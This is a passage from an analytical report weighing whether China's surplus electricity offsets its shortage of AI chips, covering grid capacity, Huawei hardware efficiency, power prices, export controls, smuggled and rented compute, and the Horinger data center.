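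These figures are for installed capacity, which makes solar power look more useful to a data center than it is. A data center that draws 1 GW day and night uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. A 1 GW solar farm in a sunny place might produce the equivalent of five hours at full output, or 5 gigawatt-hours, so matching the data center's daily use would take almost 5 GW of panels. If those panels could run the data center for ten hours of daylight, batteries would have to supply the other 14 gigawatt-hours, and a cloudy day would leave it short of power.

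Grid planners count only the share of each plant's capacity that they can rely on when demand peaks. CSIS gives PJM's shares as 13% for solar, 34% for onshore wind, 84% for coal and 95% for nuclear. By that measure, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar.

The electron gap remains after this correction. Even if all 429 GW had been solar, the lowest-rated source on the list, it would count as 56 GW at PJM's rate. That is still more than the 51 GW the United States added, before any discount on the American plants. PJM's rates reflect American weather and demand, so they are only a rough guide to China, but they would have to greatly overstate the contribution of China's new plants to reverse the result.

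Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare power capacity in 2030, three times what all the world's data centers will need, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025). Interactive Brokers quotes the bank as calling this "effective" capacity, which suggests that Goldman has already discounted wind and solar. China built much of this capacity after power shortages in 2021 and 2022, so part of it is insurance against further shortages, and planners may not want to promise that part to data centers.

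Chinese analysts have worried about rising electricity demand. Caixin Global (2025) reported that a BloombergNEF analyst estimated data centers would use 400 billion kilowatt-hours a year by 2035, four times their 2024 consumption, and that others warned of disruption if the grid did not keep pace. Later forecasts are higher. Global Neighbours reports that computing used 196 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology expects 500 billion by 2030, or 700 billion if AI grows explosively.

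The highest of these forecasts would add about 58 GW to average demand, roughly a seventh of the spare capacity Goldman estimates, so the grid could meet it even if Goldman's estimate were double the true figure. BloombergNEF expects data centers to account for only 6% of the growth in Chinese electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 38% in the United States. David Fishman, a power consultant in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that connecting a new data center to the grid is "a non-issue in China". *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes Rui Ma, a technology analyst, who reported after visiting the country's AI hubs that people there treated energy as a "solved problem".

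Location is a better objection. Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?* reports that power is tighter around the big eastern cities, where most data centers still are. Long-distance lines can bring some of the surplus east, and Zheng reports that China plans to have 420 GW of cross-country transmission capacity by 2030. AI can use the rest only if the data centers are in the west, so the national surplus becomes more useful as East Data, West Compute succeeds. The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, adds that generating electricity does not by itself create usable computing capacity. That is correct, as the half-empty data centers in the west show, but they are not half-empty because of a national electricity shortage.

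### Whether spare power makes up for weaker chips

The standard example is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips designed to compete with Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) found that each Huawei chip had about a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip. Huawei made up for this by using more than five times as many chips and joining them with optical links. The whole system reached 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, compared with 180 for Nvidia's.

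It did so by using far more electricity. By the most widely quoted figures, the Huawei system draws 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's draws 145. That is 1.86 kilowatts per PFLOPS against 0.81, or about 2.3 times the power for the same calculation. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5. They concluded that this was a real deficiency but did not limit China, because its constraint is silicon rather than power.

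If an American company filled a 1 GW data center with Nvidia's systems, it would have about 6,900 of them, containing roughly 500,000 chips, ignoring the power needed for cooling. A Chinese company would need 2.3 GW to match its computing power with Huawei's CloudMatrix systems. China can easily provide the extra 1.3 GW, but the company would also need about 1.6 million Ascend chips, and export controls restrict how many of those Huawei can have made.

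A company with spare electricity can therefore tolerate inefficient chips, but without chips it has no AI compute, however plentiful or cheap its power is.

Newer systems probably widen the gap. Huawei's Eric Xu announced in September 2025 that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for late 2026, would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, also planned for 2026, with 56.8 times as many processors. Each Huawei processor would then do about an eighth of the work of an Nvidia one, even though the name NVL144 counts each two-part Nvidia chip as two processors. Electricity use doesn't follow directly from these counts, but Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, so if Huawei fell one more year behind Nvidia, the ratio of 2.3 would rise to about 3.2. China could supply that much power too, but getting enough chips would again be harder.

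### How much cheap power is worth

The planners put electricity at up to 70% of a data center's running costs, while Aqib Zakaria estimates that it is about 5% of an AI data center's total cost over three years. Both figures can be right because running costs exclude the chips and the building. If electricity is 70% of running costs and 5% of the total, running costs are about 7% of the total.

The higher figure fits the business the planners had in mind in 2021, which was renting out rack space. A company that does this doesn't buy its customers' servers, so electricity is its largest recurring expense. The owner of an AI data center also has to buy the chips, so even free electricity would cut its total costs by only a twentieth.

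Some Chinese companies give a larger share. Baidu's chief financial officer, Henry He, said power can make up about 35% of the cost of inference (Gordon, 2026, *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race*). The figure came without a breakdown, and a share that high would be more likely with older or cheaper chips, or if part of the hardware cost were left out. Henry He also said electricity costs 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Ningxia and Gansu and 25 cents in Beijing and Shanghai. His western price is close to the just under 6 cents that China Mobile pays in Qingyang. But China Mobile's manager there said the eastern price is only 3 to 4 cents higher, so Henry He's gap of 20 cents looks much too large.

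Comparisons with the United States vary just as much. Zheng cites a Washington Post calculation that Chinese data centers pay about 3 cents, a third of the American price, while Huang guessed that American costs were four to eight times China's. Gizmodo cites Financial Times reporting that subsidies have cut some data centers' energy bills by up to half, but only for those that use Chinese chips. Halving the Qingyang price would bring it to about 3 cents, so subsidies may explain some of the difference.

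Power at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour would roughly offset the inefficiency of Huawei's systems. The American company with 1 GW of Nvidia systems would pay about $790 million a year for electricity at 9 cents, while the Chinese company with 2.3 GW of Huawei systems would pay about $610 million at 3 cents. At the unsubsidized Qingyang price, the Chinese company would pay nearly $1.2 billion.

The advantage looks even smaller per unit of output. Hu Rong, who runs a research institute owned by one of China's two big grid companies, told Caixin Global (2026) that generating a million tokens takes 0.1 to 0.3 kilowatt-hours, and that this gives China's green power hubs a cost advantage. At that rate, a price difference of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would save 0.6 to 1.8 cents per million tokens. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares the total cost of data centers in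 the two countries and concludes that the United States can build much more cost-efficient ones, because its better chips outweigh its more expensive power.

CSIS notes that xAI rented mobile gas generators in Memphis because it didn't want to wait for the grid, even though their electricity costs far more per unit than a large power plant's. A company that does this cares about getting electricity soon and hardly at all about its price. This weakens the claim that cheap power gives China an advantage but strengthens the claim that plentiful power does, since a Chinese company that already had the chips would rarely have to wait for electricity.

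The price of electricity should matter more as chips age. Once a company has paid for its chips, most of what it can save by switching them off is the cost of electricity. An American owner may retire old chips because power is expensive, or because newer chips would make better use of a limited grid connection, while a Chinese owner keeps old chips running. Getting a few more years from each old chip would help a country that is short of new ones.

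## The case that chips limit China more than electricity helps it

People who think chips matter more than power mostly accept that China has the better electricity supply. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in everything AI needs, including electricity, except computing hardware. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) lists "abundant and cheap energy" among the strengths of Chinese AI developers. But a power plant adds no AI compute until there are chips for it to run. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls the need for energy "downstream of the need for AI chips".

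Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, so this conclusion suits it. The AI Futures Project also wants stricter enforcement, although its forecasters would prefer that the two countries stop racing.

### Why China can't make enough chips

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. The US government denies export licenses for them by default, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). China therefore has to make more of its own chips, but export controls also cover the memory and manufacturing equipment it needs to make them.

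Memory is currently the tighter limit. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor, with thousands of fine connections between the two. A language model has to read its parameters from memory for each new token it writes, so a processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

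Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half of them would use memory that is slower and cheaper than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 would use HBM from the stockpile or HBM smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 would use HBM smuggled more recently. Only 240,000 would use HBM made in China.

Researchers add up chips of different strengths in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure reaches only 6%. McGuire, who deliberately set Huawei's production high, also found about 4% for 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. Anthropic gives the same two figures, probably taken from McGuire's analysis rather than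 estimated separately.

These comparisons probably overstate Huawei's relative performance because they use the chips' rated speeds, and Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

The equipment limit will last longer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and export controls keep it from selling them to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Its best mass-production process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the one the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*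 (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that fewer than half of the advanced chips SMIC produced worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

Huawei's recent output has also relied heavily on foreign parts. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in violation of the controls. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

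### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei has a large AI data center in Horinger, the East Data, West Compute cluster in Inner Mongolia. The data center has what the program was meant to provide, including land and nearby power, and it uses chips from China's strongest chip designer.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the data center's size for Epoch AI from satellite images. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers and probably hold no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Colored traces of moving fans in the images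 indicated that three of the four were running by August 2026.

The researchers could not see which chips were inside, so they assumed that each building held the kinds Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. They counted only 76% of the racks as full, the reported rate for the area. They estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these equal 81,000 H100s in computing power and use 170 megawatts, not counting cooling.

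Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much AI compute as Horinger. The estimate for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range would be only an eighth of Colossus 2. If Inner Mongolia's official total of 363,000 PFLOPS is at FP16, Colossus 2 has about three times as much AI compute as the whole region. People's Daily reports that the region's capacity has nearly quadrupled in less than two years.

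Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs and found only two sites likely to be as large as Horinger or slightly larger: VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu, one of the program's eastern clusters. By their figures, all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 would fill eight or nine sites like Horinger.

Horinger is growing more slowly than its American rivals. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would be about 3% of the size of the largest data center by early 2028.

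### How much electricity China's AI chips need

By the author's own rough estimate, all of China's AI compute needs about 4 GW of power. That is 0.7% of the 543 GW of generating capacity China added in 2025, or 0.9% if cooling and other overheads add a fifth. China's official compute total in March 2026 was 1.88 million PFLOPS at FP16. An H100 is rated at 0.989 PFLOPS at that precision, so the total is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each, and applying that ratio to the national total gives 4 GW.

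The estimate assumes that:

- the official total is accurate and counts chips the way Nvidia rates the H100;
- the average Chinese AI chip is as efficient as those at Horinger, although many are Nvidia chips that use less power for the same work;
- every chip runs at full power all the time, which makes the result too high.

Newer Huawei chips may need more power. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building implies 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which would raise the total to about 7 GW. But even if only 13% of the 543 GW of new generating capacity counted as dependable, the rate PJM uses for solar, it would still provide 71 GW.

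ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* supports the starting figure with an independent count. It added up chips by source in spring 2026 and found about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. The two figures may agree partly by luck, since the official total probably leaves out some smuggled chips.

China could power far more chips than it has. If it had seven times as much AI compute, all as inefficient as Horinger's, the chips would need about 28 GW. That is about 7% of the 400 GW of spare capacity that Goldman Sachs expects China to have in 2030.

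### The gap between the two countries

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That gives the United States roughly a sevenfold lead. The shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which bases them on customs records.

Everlyn and colleagues put data center capacity at 56 GW in the United States and 24 GW in China, a much smaller gap than the one in AI compute. American data centers therefore have roughly three times as much AI compute per gigawatt as Chinese ones. The ratio is approximate because both totals include ordinary servers and Huawei's chips use more power, but it suggests that China has a greater shortage of chips than of data centers to put them in.

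Lack of money could also explain the gap. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and he attributes the difference mainly to the chip shortage. But Chinese companies also earn much less from AI. Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese AI firms take in about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

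Tencent said that chip supply held down its investment in 2025, which supports McGuire's explanation for that year. By 2026 money was becoming a limit too. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested $20 billion in the second quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and all three spent more cash than they brought in. Everlyn and colleagues conclude that the chip shortage has not stopped Chinese companies from building and filling AI data centers remarkably fast.

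### Chips from other sources

Chinese companies don't depend only on Huawei and its domestic competitors. ChinaTalk estimated how much AI compute they could use in spring 2026:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

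China's legal chip purchases could soon grow, because in December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip previously allowed. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double the official national total. China could easily power them, since they would need about 6 GW at Horinger's ratio and less in practice because H200s are more efficient than the ratio assumes. Export controls are the main reason China's spare electricity is of so little use for AI, so loosening them would make it much more useful.

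McGuire's figure of three million was a scenario, not a forecast. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk still described H200 orders as in "regulatory limbo". Beijing may also limit purchases. It refused imports of some weaker Nvidia chips, which McGuire interprets as a negotiating tactic, though Beijing may also have wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

Smuggling is already a large source of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute. Trade records give the estimate some support, because China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers.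 Smuggled chips are harder to use in very large clusters because Nvidia won't service them.

Renting is the largest source and mostly legal, because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese companies' leased data center capacity abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. That figure doesn't include hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western cloud companies.

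ChinaTalk doubts that distant data centers are useful for large-scale training, citing latency. A reader objected that latency shouldn't prevent training abroad. The reader is probably right, because training can tolerate latency, which is also why it can move to western China. Anthropic cites Financial Times reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their main models in Southeast Asia.

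Renting compute abroad weakens the argument that export controls keep China short of AI compute. But it doesn't support the argument that electricity decides the AI competition, because a Chinese model trained in Malaysia uses Malaysian power. Even with all four sources included, ChinaTalk's total for China is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a seventh of the 20 million it gives for the world.

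### Chinese models are close behind

The best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). American developers therefore have only a short lead in published models despite a sevenfold lead in AI compute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, similarly rates China level with the G7 and its partners in AI models, although the G7 group dominates chips and cloud computing.

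In 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast that China would stay three to six months behind the US through 2028, with about a fifth of America's AI compute. American chips are divided among many companies, so the largest American project might have 15% to 20% of the world's total. China could have 10% in a single project if it pooled most of its chips. New methods also spread quickly between companies, which helps whoever is behind.

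Anthropic attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to smuggled chips, rented chips and "distillation attacks", in which Chinese developers use fake accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them. Anthropic isn't neutral, because its models are among those being copied. If it is right, Chinese developers stay close partly because American companies keep releasing better models to copy, and they would have more trouble getting ahead of the models they learn from.

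Even with models that lag only slightly, China still needs chips to run them. Chinese suppliers are making some progress in providing these chips. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors in Zhengzhou, in central China. Used only for inference, the cluster could reportedly meet 5% to 10% of the country's demand for tokens. At that rate, ten to twenty such clusters would meet current demand, but demand is growing.

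DeepSeek reportedly plans a data center in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the site would have about as much computing power as Horinger has now. It would use at least half of the 320,000 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

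### After 2030

China's position should improve if the competition lasts into the next decade. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces and extends its export controls. Its forecasters agree that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI come that late.

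In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 20 times its 2026 output. At Horinger's ratio, these would need 25 to 38 GW, which China could probably supply. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits on top of each other, to make up for transistors that it can't shrink, but its first AI chip built this way isn't due until 2030. Nvidia plans to do the same in 2028 with smaller transistors. Huawei's plans may be changing, since it presented a faster schedule in September 2026, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

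American companies will need much more power because they will have so many more chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If efficiency improves by 40% a year from the level of Nvidia's 2025 system, those chips would need about 30 GW. Not all of them would go to the United States, but the country added only 51 GW of generating capacity of all kinds in 2024.

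Political opposition could make the shortage worse. Texas froze grid connections and air permits for data centers in August 2026, and developers across the country canceled at least 21 large projects between July and early November, according to Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026). In the article's extreme case, companies finish the data centers already under construction but never start the rest. American capacity would then stop growing around 2028, at 120 to 150 GW. Better chips and methods would still multiply effective AI compute about sixfold each year, compared with 12 to 15 times if construction continued. The slower growth would give China time to catch up, but only if it could get the chips.
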